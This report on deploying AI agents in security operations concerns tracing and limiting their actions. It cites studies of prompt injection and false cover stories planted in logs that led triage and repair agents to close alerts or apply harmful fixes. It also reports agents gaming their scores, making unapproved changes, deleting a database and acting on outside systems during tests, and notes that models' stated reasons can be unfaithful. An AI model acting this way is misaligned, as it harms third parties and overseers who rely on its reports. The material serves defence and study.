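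Suppose a server is down only when it restarts to install updates, which takes ten minutes every month. That is two hours a year, so its uptime is 99.98%. An agent scored on uptime can raise this to 100% by disabling updates. Its score improves immediately, while the unpatched flaws don't affect it until an attacker uses one.

Narrower permissions wouldn't easily stop an agent from disabling updates to avoid downtime. An agent responsible for keeping servers running has good reason to control when they restart, and if it can postpone a restart once, it can keep postponing it. The company could stop counting planned restarts as downtime, but the agent could then record a crash as a planned restart. Counting a server as down whenever a critical patch is two weeks late would remove the benefit of disabling updates. Each correction deals only with a shortcut someone has thought of, so the company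 also needs some fixed limits that don't depend on how it measures the agent's performance.

Canale (2026) may have produced a real example by accident in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Canale trained a small language model to triage alerts from a simulated company, first on labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm, half a point for sending a real attack to an analyst, and nothing for sending a false alarm to an analyst. It lost 1 point for closing a real attack.

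If p is the probability that an alert is a real attack, the average scores are:

closing the alert: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

sending it to an analyst: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to an analyst whenever p, the chance that the alert is a real attack, is below 0.4. At a 35% chance, the model scores an average of 0.30 for closing the alert and 0.175 for sending it on. Few security teams would want such an alert closed without an analyst seeing it.

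After reinforcement learning, the model closed 94% to 99% of false alarms, up from 89%, but it also closed more alerts about real attacks. For attack types missing from its training, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% afterward, across six training runs.

Canale treats the scoring as a possible explanation that the experiment couldn't test directly. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results. In a separate run, with training that included every type of attack, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attacks the model closed from 27% to 16%, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning always makes triage worse. But a company could create the same incentive without training a model, by judging a triage agent on how many alerts it closes.

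A case from Australia shows specification gaming in ordinary use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes the incident, which ABC News reported on 10 August 2026. A user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes, and the assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

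The Directorate doesn't say whether the booking system let any customer make these changes or the assistant exploited a flaw, so this may not be purely a case of permitted access. The case does show that an agent can harm someone other than the person who instructed it. In a security team, an agent with the right to edit the change schedule might be told to get an urgent patch into tonight's change window. It could make room by deleting another team's slot, and the person who asked would see only that the patch went in.

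### Evidence written by attackers

Attackers can make an agent take harmful actions by writing some of the text it reads, and a security agent can't avoid reading such text. When someone tries to break into a website, the server may record the address they requested, the browser name they sent and the usernames they tried. The attacker can choose all three, and detection software may copy them into the alert the agent reads.

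An attacker who targets an agent through documents or websites has to place text where the agent will later find it, but in a SOC the logging system delivers the text as part of its normal work (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026, *Poisoning the Watchtower*). According to Seymour's DEF CON poster, *Poisoning the SOC*, the injected text can hide an attack, send the agent after a decoy, keep it from reaching any conclusion, or make it a confused deputy that uses its tools for the attacker.

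Hostile text can contain an order or a lie. Orders work through prompt injection, where the agent treats data as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying fault "instruction boundary collapse", a failure to keep instructions separate from the content an agent is working on. A lie can work even when the agent keeps them separate. If a log entry gives a false reason for a suspicious action, the agent can treat the entry only as evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. In recent experiments, lies have worked much better than plain orders.

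### False explanations for a fault

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Such an agent typically starts when errors accumulate. It reads the system's telemetry (its logs and other measurements), decides what caused the errors, and proposes or applies a fix.

The attacker in the study had no special access and knew nothing about the agent. The attacker used only the public side of an application to cause errors whose records contained a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "fix". One "fix" was to return to an older software version with a known security flaw.

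The researchers tested every combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three kinds of harmful fix, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent chose the attacker's fix in 90% of the 180 trials. GPT-4.1 chose the harmful fix in 84% of its trials, and the older GPT-4o did so in 96%. The attack succeeded least often, in 82% of trials, against a hotel booking system that recorded only the web addresses visitors requested, because the encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text.

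Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard prompt injections, which give the agent plain orders, in the setup that had been easiest to attack. None worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these trials. The false explanations, however, consistently got past three detectors designed to catch prompt injection.

The 90% figure probably overstates the danger in some deployments. A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed fix matched the attacker's, even though a person who had to approve the fix could still have refused it. The test applications also had no real fault, so the agent had no true explanation to weigh against the false one. But an approver might be fooled too, because the agents often added accurate details to the false explanation. One agent, for example, looked up the server software's exact version and included it in its diagnosis.

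Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that relies on a repair agent rarely needing visitors' exact words. Before the agent goes into use, the software sends a marker text through every public input it can find and notes where the marker appears in the telemetry. From then on, it replaces whatever appears in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused 300 errors.

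None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them against this defence. The defence could still fail if the search for inputs missed one, or if the attacker reached the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool.

Pasquini and colleagues expect the attacks to work in SOCs too, but didn't test this. The defence would probably be less useful there. A triage agent can't judge a phishing email if it sees only the label "Email#7", and it can't tell whether a command is malicious without reading it. The labels could still help with searches through many sign-in records, where the agent needs to know which entries match rather than what they contain.

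### Injected text in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, synthetic security log entries and asked it to label them as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or advise on how to respond. They added four kinds of text to the malicious entries: plain orders, false claims to speak for the security team, imitations of the system's own formatting and conclusions, and orders made to look like encoded data. They tested each combination of kind of text, task and defence on 120 malicious entries.

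The table shows how often the injected text succeeded. The last three columns give the result for whichever kind of text worked best.

| Defence | Average, all texts and tasks | Labels, best text | Summaries, best text | Advice, best text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Fields marked, suspicious phrases removed | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
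| Fields marked, answers limited to fixed options | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work because they include plain orders and fake encoded data, which seldom worked and which a sensible attacker would stop using. Against the most effective attack text for each task, the defence with the best average still let through 20% to 38% of attacks. Overall, it did no better than removing suspicious phrases.

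The model never labelled an entry containing a plain order as harmless, so it could recognise the attacks. False claims of authority had a 68% success rate on labels, which must therefore be due to the injected text.

Summaries were the most vulnerable. They rarely described an attack as harmless. More often they omitted it, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A check that looks only for the word "harmless" would miss nearly all of these failures, and an analyst who reads the summary but not the log might miss them too.

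The study covers one small model without tools, and models vary widely. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and run commands to fix problems. In one test condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the exact command an attacker had placed in the logs, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86.2% of trials. When instructed not to execute fixes, most of the models never ran the command, but Llama still did in 30% of trials.

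A company can therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different model. But a result of zero in 160 trials with a fixed set of texts doesn't show that the model would resist a text written specifically for it.

### Attackers who adapt

Canale's simulation first used fixed texts that read like instructions. These texts led Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to wrongly close one case, but did not lead the stronger Gemini 4 to close any. Canale then had another language model play an attacker that adapted its text. The attacker wrote text for fields an intruder would control and tried again if the triage model didn't close the alert.

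Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attack alerts without injected text. With injected text, the attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28 alerts without injected text. The attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 at the first attempt, and no more within four.

The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that another team had authorised the activity for an urgent repair. Canale had instructed the models to treat every field as untrusted data. That instruction can stop a model from following an order in a log entry, but the model still has to judge whether a claim in the entry is true.

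If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within a dozen attempts. The Gemini 4 results suggest that attempts aren't independent, and that a model that rejects one cover story tends to reject the next. This evidence is weak because it comes from 24 alerts and a small attacking model. A real intruder also wouldn't see the verdict directly, although they would notice if the SOC cut off their access.

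A fixed policy roughly halved the attacker's success rate, from 56% to 30% for flash-lite and from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4. The policy let the model close an alert only if the alert's risk score was low enough and the model stated high confidence. Canale also tested a complete system in which one attack could raise alerts on several linked accounts and machines. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the analysts and failed each time. In two of them, it got Gemini 4 to close an alert, but the attack had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks are too few to establish how reliable this protection is.

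Cover stories also fool some human analysts, but an analyst can phone the team that supposedly authorised the repair. An agent can make a similar check if it has read access to the company's change records and must find a matching entry before it closes the alert. The attacker would then have to falsify those records too. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that a model advising on how to respond shouldn't be allowed to recommend inaction unless software can check the evidence for it.

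### The evaluation incidents of summer 2026

In three incidents made public in July and August 2026, AI agents acted against outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's models left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Anthropic's models reached the live systems of three organisations from a test environment that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs at the institute.

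Of the three incidents, only AISI's involved internet access that the testers had deliberately given the agents. AISI allowed it so that the agents could download tools. Lowenstein warns that treating the incidents as one problem will lead to the wrong remedies. For example, a more secure test environment might have contained OpenAI's models, but AISI's agents never tried to break out of theirs.

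The 10 runs out of 122 don't show how often an agent used for patching or triage at a company would misbehave. In the tests, agents had to solve hacking challenges, and both OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards that normally restrict such activity. Of the 19 actions AISI found, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most belonged to one sustained effort. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting on real systems.

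Some of the conditions behind the AISI incident could easily arise in a company. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its limits. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even when they had what they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because it hadn't seemed necessary. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

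A company can create a similar situation by telling a compliance agent to get every laptop encrypted when three of them are too old to support encryption. The agent can then meet the goal only by dropping those three from the inventory. The company should explicitly forbid such shortcuts and accept "three laptops can't be encrypted" as a successful result.

A company will normally have the model's safeguards switched on, but they may do little to prevent the harms described here. Safeguards against hacking are meant to detect signs of an attack. They would probably allow an agent to disable updates, close an alert or delete another team's slot in a schedule, because these actions look like ordinary administration.

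## Tracing an agent's actions

An agent leaves much the same log entry whether it disables an update for a good reason or a bad one. To find out what went wrong, a company therefore needs traceability, the ability to establish afterwards which agent did what, on whose authority and on what grounds. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, observes that security teams can describe what an agent is allowed to do, and asks whether they can prove what it did.

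### Four questions about one firewall rule

Suppose that an intruder breaks into a warehouse server through a gap in a company's firewall (an invented example). According to the firewall log, the account of Maria Keller, a network engineer, changed rule 212 two weeks earlier, at 14:07 on a Tuesday. The rule used to admit remote connections to the server only from head office. Since the change, it has admitted them from anywhere on the internet. An investigator has four questions:

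- Which agent acted, if it was an agent at all?
- On whose authority did it act?
- What did it change?
- On what grounds did it make the change?

The firewall log shows what changed at 14:07, but it makes it look as if Keller, who was at lunch, made the change herself. That morning she had asked a coordinating agent to fix the warehouse's connection problems. That agent created a sub-agent for network settings, which ran under Keller's account. The sub-agent read a support ticket in which a contractor asked for access from any location, and it opened the firewall rule.

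The investigator could piece this together only from several logs.

| Log | Which agent? | Whose authority? | What changed? | On what grounds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firewall | Wrongly suggests Keller | Keller's account, not her request | Old and new rule | Nothing |
| Sign-in system | A program used Keller's account | Keller's account, not her request | Nothing | Nothing |
| Coordinating agent | A sub-agent got the task | Keller's request in her own words | Nothing | Keller's request |
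| Sub-agent | The sub-agent's name | The coordinating agent's order | The command sent to the firewall | The ticket and a stated reason |

If the company deleted the sub-agent's log when the sub-agent finished, nobody would find the ticket. The investigator also needs a link between the four logs, such as a shared task number. Otherwise, only similar timestamps connect the entries, and those are weak evidence on a busy day.

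Authority depends on both what an account is allowed to do and what its user asked for, and the two are easy to confuse. Keller's account had the right to change any firewall rule, and she did ask for help with the warehouse's connections, but she never asked anyone to open the server to the whole internet. A company that looks only at the account's rights will hold her responsible for a decision she didn't make.

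### How the trail gets lost

Keller's case began with a shared identity. NIST acknowledges that such problems are decades old, but agents make them worse because a dozen programs may now act through one employee's account. Giving each agent its own identity solves this part of the problem and also helps control access.

Delegation is harder to fix. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work down long chains that operators can't always see. Suppose a company's systems correctly record 95% of handovers between agents, and a typical task involves four handovers. If the failures are independent, the company has a complete chain for only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of such tasks. The agencies recommend that every delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of who granted which right to whom. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*,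 a Japanese summary of a NIST post from August 2026, one candidate technology is the transaction token, which carries the original authorisation along a chain of calls.

Tools can also act outside the part of the network that the company monitors. An agent's log might contain only "ran the rule clean-up script" when the script changed 40 firewall rules. That entry is accurate, but an investigator can learn about the 40 rules only from the firewall. If the tool belongs to an outside company, the investigator may have no access to its logs. The six agencies note that an attacker could use such a tool to take data out unnoticed.

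Investigators often reproduce a fault in ordinary software to find its cause. This works less well with agents, which may act differently on identical prompts. The agencies attribute the differences to randomness in the model, other text in its context, and changes in its surroundings. Failing to reproduce a fault therefore doesn't show that the agent didn't cause it. If the sub-agent opens the rule in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five repeats will all miss the fault.

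Finally, a complete log may be too long to read. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a team of agents for alert triage with a single agent that had the same tools. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security company. The team had a lower false-positive rate (14.2% against 24.9%) but processed 23,600 tokens (pieces of words) per alert, compared with 4,152 for the single agent. At about three-quarters of a word per token, the team processed about 17,700 words per alert. It took two and a half minutes over a typical alert, but a person would need more than an hour to read that much text.

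Much of the extra text came from messages between the agents and fuller output from their tools. CORTEX also produces a structured report with links to the evidence, which an analyst can read much faster. But the report is a summary by a language model, so it may omit the step that went wrong.

### An error that no single log reveals

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the plan. Because each has a limited role, it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

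To see why, imagine that three agents maintain a company's user accounts. The retrieval agent fetches a staff list that is three weeks old. A new engineer isn't on it, so the planning agent concludes that her account belongs to nobody and puts it on a list for removal. The third agent disables every account on that list. Each agent followed its instructions using the information it had, and none of the three logs contains an error message.

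The retrieval agent used an old list, but perhaps nobody told it that the date mattered. The planning agent could have checked the date, but perhaps it received only the names. So the fault may lie with whoever designed the handover between them. An investigator could see this by tracing the staff list and its date through all three agents. The agencies recommend a unified audit log of everything agents send each other, which would make this possible. They also advise companies to assign responsibility for errors explicitly. Otherwise, the teams that run the three agents could blame each other.

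### A model's explanation as evidence

The sub-agent's log in Keller's case might contain the sentence "I opened rule 212 because the contractor travels and needs access." A language model generated this sentence, and nothing guarantees that the stated reason matches the process that led to the action, so it may not answer the question about grounds, though it appears to.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how well models' written reasoning matches what influences their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

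METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that such results can look worse than they are. A model can follow a simple hint without working anything out, so it has little to write down. When METR made the hints so complicated that the models had to work through them, the written reasoning nearly always showed them doing so.

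The two results are compatible, but together they aren't very reassuring for security work. A complicated plan probably leaves traces in a model's reasoning, while a short false claim may influence the model without appearing there. The contractor's ticket is a short false claim, as are the cover stories that have fooled triage models in experiments. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and neither study tested agents that manage a company's network, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products.

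Training a model to give reasons doesn't fully solve the problem of tracing its actions. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train models to write three to five short points before each verdict, because a bare verdict leaves no audit trail and 8 to 15 steps of reasoning take too long for a busy security operations center. They build the training examples from alerts that already have correct labels. A language model writes reasons for each label, and they keep the steps that most affect the label's probability.

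Zhao and colleagues report 94.2% accuracy in grading risk. This measures whether the verdicts were right, not whether the points led to them. A model that learns which reasons usually accompany a label could also give plausible reasons for a wrong verdict. An analyst can still check the points faster than a long chain of reasoning.

Explanations a model gives after the event are weaker still. If someone asks an agent a week later why it opened the rule, the model writes a new answer from whatever text it has at that point, which may not include the ticket. The Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked" was such an answer.

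A better method is to test the stated reason. The investigator restores the original inputs, connects the sub-agent to a copy of the firewall, and runs the sub-agent 20 times with the contractor's ticket and 20 times without. If the sub-agent opens the rule in 17 runs with the ticket and in one without, the ticket almost certainly influenced the decision, regardless of the reason the model gave. The test requires the saved inputs, the settings and the same version of the model, but the model's maker may have withdrawn that version by then.

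The model's explanation is still worth keeping because it can lead the investigator to the ticket. The six agencies recommend checking what an agent writes about itself by comparing its stated intentions with its behaviour, and its reports with the system logs.

The grounds can also determine what kind of incident a company has had. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published practices for incidents in which agents escape control. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define such an incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it to take. Keller's company needs the contractor's ticket to tell whether it had one. If an attacker planted instructions in the ticket, the incident was a prompt injection. If the ticket was genuine and the agent went beyond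 its task, it may have been a control incident, and the company should look for the fault in the agent.

### A complete record of one patch

An adequate record lets a reader answer all four questions without asking the agent. The table shows an invented example, in which an agent patches the PDF reader on a company's test laptops.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Agent identity | patch-agent-03, version 2.4, and the exact name of its model |
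| Delegating person | Daniel Okafor, laptop team, with no other agent in between |
| Task | Change request 4471: update the PDF reader from 8.4.1 to 8.4.2 on the 50 laptops in the test group |
| Inputs read | The maker's security notice, fetched at 09:58, and the 09:00 scan that lists the 50 laptops |
| Tool call and parameters | Deploy package 8.4.2 to the test group and restart after 18:00 |
| Policy decision | Allowed at 10:40 under rule 17, which permits changes to at most 100 test laptops |
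| Approver | Lena Fischer, 10:42, for exactly these parameters |
| Result | 48 laptops on version 8.4.2 at 19:30 and two failures because of full disks, according to the device management system |
| How to undo it | Reinstall 8.4.1 from the saved package |

The agent's identity includes its version because a new model or new instructions can suddenly change its behaviour. If the number of alerts it closes doubles on the day of an update, investigators can use the version number to link the increase to the update.

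The record should list the delegating person and the task together. In Keller's case, it would show her request to fix the warehouse's connections next to a command that opened a server to the internet. A reviewer could see the mismatch without knowing anything about the model.

The inputs are the hardest field to fill in well. The company should keep a copy of anything an outsider can edit, not just its web address, because the page may change and attackers have good reason to remove their text afterwards. For the company's own scan results, which it stores anyway, a reference is enough.

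The record of a tool call should include its full parameters, because "deployed an update" could describe 50 laptops or 5,000. The policy decision comes from a policy decision point, software outside the model that allows or refuses each action the agent requests. The company should record refusals too, because an agent that was refused twelve times before it made a request the rules allowed may have been looking for a way around them.

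An approver's name proves only that someone approved the request, so the record should include what Fischer saw at 10:42. @IT reports that NIST is also concerned about this field, because people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without thinking, which weakens accountability.

The result should come from the device management system, which has its own connection to the laptops. An agent can report success because a command returned no error, even though two laptops are still on the old version. The entry on how to undo the change needs information from before the change, such as the old text of firewall rule 212, so the agent's software has to save it first.

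### Logs that an agent can't rewrite

A company can stop an agent from deleting logs, as the update agent did with the firewall's, by using an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. An administrator of the storage system may still be able to bypass this restriction. A tamper-evident log lets others detect a change even if they couldn't prevent it.

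The usual technique relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each log entry gets a fingerprint that also depends on the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and an intruder alters entry 400, replacing "any location" with "head office". The fingerprint of entry 400 no longer matches its text. If the intruder corrects the fingerprint, entry 401 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

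An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all 601 fingerprints from entry 400 onwards. To catch this, the company has to store the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as a system run by another team or an outside firm. If it does this every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour without leaving evidence. If an intruder deletes the end of the log, the remaining entries are still consistent with each other, but the company can detect the deletion because the entry that matches the stored fingerprint is missing.

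None of this prevents an agent that writes its own audit log from adding a false entry or leaving one out, because the fingerprints would still match. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection could make it do either. So the agent shouldn't even be able to add entries.

The firewall, the device management system and the policy decision point should each send their own entries to the log. The model's reasoning exists only inside the agent, but the software that runs the model can automatically copy it to another machine. As long as the agent can't change that software, it can't choose what goes into the log.

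NIST's position on logging agents' actions became more definite during 2026. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a "tamper-proof and verifiable manner". In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. Detecting tampering is a more realistic aim than preventing it, since most systems have at least one administrator who could alter the logs.

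### Shared formats

A company may run agents from Microsoft, Google and a start-up. If their logs use different names for the same field, someone has to translate the names before one search can cover all three. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for measurements and logs, is working on common field names for AI systems.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in the version from before the project moved these rules elsewhere, has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the exact model that replied and settings that help to repeat a run. It has none for the delegating person, the approver or the policy decision. Recording the model's input and output text is optional, and according to the documentation that text probably contains sensitive information. With the default settings, an investigator could therefore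 identify the agent but would learn little about who authorized its actions or why it took them.

Companies can add their own fields, but other companies will choose different names for them, which defeats the purpose of a shared format. The existing names are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release replaced the field that names the AI provider, so a search for the old name misses records that use the new one. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing software should not switch formats by default, so a company's logs can contain both the old and new formats. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the conventions got their own repository in June 2026, were still marked as in development, and had no official release there by 21 August.

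NIST's work on identity addresses the missing fields more directly. Booth and colleagues propose linking each agent's actions to its own identity and to the user who delegated the task. They also want to track where prompts and input data came from, which an investigator would need to know to establish the grounds for an action. One of their three possible use cases is agents that take or recommend security actions, which carry a higher risk because security data is sensitive.

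The February paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update, which adds that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page at NIST's NCCoE, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write instead of AI.) A company that deploys agents today will have to design its own record and expect to convert it later.

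### Logging duties that apply to security agents

The EU's AI Act looks like the most relevant law. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies that use such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. But these duties don't apply yet, and most security agents will probably fall outside them. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that monitors employees' behaviour to find dishonest insiders could still count as high-risk, because the category also includes some systems that monitor people at work.

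Older rules cover more agents because they apply to anything that accesses certain systems. The security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires health care providers to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. A 2024 EU regulation requires cloud providers, managed security firms and some other digital businesses to log privileged access and changes to critical configuration, where appropriate. Companies that handle payment cards are bound by contract to follow their industry's standard, PCI DSS, which requires them to log the user, event, time and affected resource and to keep the entries for twelve months.

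These rules mainly concern who acted and what changed, and they don't require a record of which ticket the agent read. Keller's firewall log has every item on that list (a user, an event, a time and a resource) but records the wrong actor.

The October practices from NIST and its partners are voluntary. They are aimed at organisations that train or evaluate agents, although National Law Review says they can also apply to organisations that deploy agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. A company damaged by someone else's agent can't count on seeing that agent's logs, so it depends on its own logs.

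Six months of log retention may also be too short. Wei and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Log entries from the first day would then be deleted about two months before the breach was contained. PCI DSS's twelve-month retention would cover the whole period.

### Sensitive data and cost

Critics of full logging have a strong argument about privacy. An agent that investigates a stolen account reads private emails, and one that repairs servers may come across passwords in old scripts. A log of everything these agents read puts copies of those emails and passwords in one place, which makes the log a valuable target for intruders. It may also let analysts see colleagues' messages that they couldn't otherwise open.

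The company can reduce this risk by storing references instead of copies where the original is safe, and by removing passwords before storage. It can also encrypt sensitive text with a separate key for each case and keep it outside the main log, which then holds only a fingerprint of the text. When the company has to delete an employee's data, it destroys the key, and the chain of fingerprints remains intact. Someone could recover a short text, such as a phone number, from its fingerprint by trying all the possibilities, so the software should add a random value to the text before fingerprinting it and store that value with the encrypted copy.

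Storage cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. At roughly four characters per token, CORTEX's 23,600 tokens come to about 94 kilobytes per alert. A SOC that handles 10,000 alerts a day would store about 345 gigabytes a year. Even at an assumed $3 per gigabyte for searchable storage, that is about $1,000 a year. Storing the records of agents that process images or entire disks would cost far more.

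The main cost is people's time. Nobody will read 10,000 records a day, so the company needs short structured fields for searching and the full text only for the cases it investigates. It could also keep full records of actions that change something and less text for steps where an agent only looks something up. Closing an alert should count as a change, because a wrongly closed alert may be the first thing an investigator has to explain.

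Some companies will still decide, for good reasons, not to store what their agents read. They will then often be unable to tell why an agent acted, and should consider this when choosing which actions it may complete without approval.

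## Limits enforced outside the model

A record of an agent's actions helps only after the damage is done, so a company has to limit the agent beforehand to prevent damage. It can write "never delete logs" in the agent's instructions, or it can block deletions with separate software that sits between the agent and the logs. Security engineers generally prefer separate software for any limit that matters, because the model can't change it.

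### The argument for outside enforcement

The case rests on four claims:

1. A language model can't reliably tell its orders apart from the material it works on.
2. A limit that exists only as text therefore works only if the model reads it correctly and gives it more weight than everything else it has read. Replit's agent deleted a live database despite eleven written warnings.
3. Software that compares a request with fixed rules gives the same answer whatever the model has read.
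4. The agent can affect other systems only through requests that this software can intercept.

Experiments support the first three claims. Many of these experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while exposed to text planted in emails, files or web pages to divert it. *NOMOS* (2026) compares several defences on one set of these tasks. Without a defence, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded. Marking outside text as untrusted reduced this to 36.5%, and repeating the user's request after each step reduced it to 31.9%. Both defences only prompt the model to be more careful. A gate that checked every request against fixed rules reduced the success rate to zero.

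The claim that software can intercept every request is the weakest, because it depends on how the company built the system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. FORGE covers only the software libraries the researchers connected to it, so an agent whose code opens its own network connection can bypass it. A company has to close such routes before it can rely on the rules.

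### When every rule permits the wrong action

Fixed rules can also permit a wrong action. Suppose an agent may disable an employee's account if a high-severity alert names that account, up to five times an hour. An attacker enters wrong passwords for the on-call engineer's account until an alert appears, and the agent disables the account, locking out the person who would have responded to the break-in. The rules allowed this because the agent used its own identity and a permitted tool, the alert was real, and this was the first account it disabled that hour.

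The company can add a rule that protects on-call staff, but the attacker can then pick someone else. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover an unsafe action that the policy permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent allowed to send email can leak data in a plausible message.

External limits are therefore necessary but not sufficient. In this example, they cap the damage at five accounts an hour instead of 5,000, but they don't help the agent choose the right accounts.

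### Identity and credentials

An agent with its own identity signs its requests with its own private cryptographic key, and other systems check the signature with the matching public key. Because each agent has its own key, the company can cut off one agent without stopping the rest. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents and services prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything.

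A signature proves which agent sent a request but not who prompted it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway built around identity and tests it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gateway blocked the attackers' payments using a list of known payees. Identity played no part, because the same agent sent both the requests prompted by the planted text and those prompted by the real user.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. The agent starts with no right to change anything. When someone approves a task, a separate service issues a token that specifies the agent, the task, the devices and an expiry time. If the token covers 50 laptops for 30 minutes, an attacker who steals it after 20 minutes can use it only on those laptops and only for the remaining ten minutes. The agent must not control the service, or it could issue itself a new token.

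The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency tells organisations to count every key, grant and signed-in session an agent can use when estimating how much damage it could do. A token that expires after 30 minutes does little to limit that damage if the agent's machine also has an administrator's session open.

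### Checking every call

A policy decision point checks tool calls, which are structured requests such as "install this package on these devices". Software holds each call before it reaches the target system, gathers the relevant facts, and compares them with the rules. It then passes the call on, refuses it or sends it to a person.

The facts these rules check must come from outside the agent. For example, the name of the person who requested a change should come from the system where staff request changes. If the agent reports the name instead, a planted ticket can supply a false one, and the rules will approve the call based on it.

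Checking permissions on each call takes so little time that speed is no reason to check them only at start-up. With 32 agents running at once, the median check in Palumbo and colleagues' system took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side.

The rules are usually an allow list, which names the permitted tools and the permitted values for each parameter. Anything not on the list is blocked, including attacks and legitimate work that nobody foresaw. In the *aiAuthZ* test, the list of known payees blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. An update agent would have the same problem with the first patch from a new supplier.

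### Isolation and separate roles

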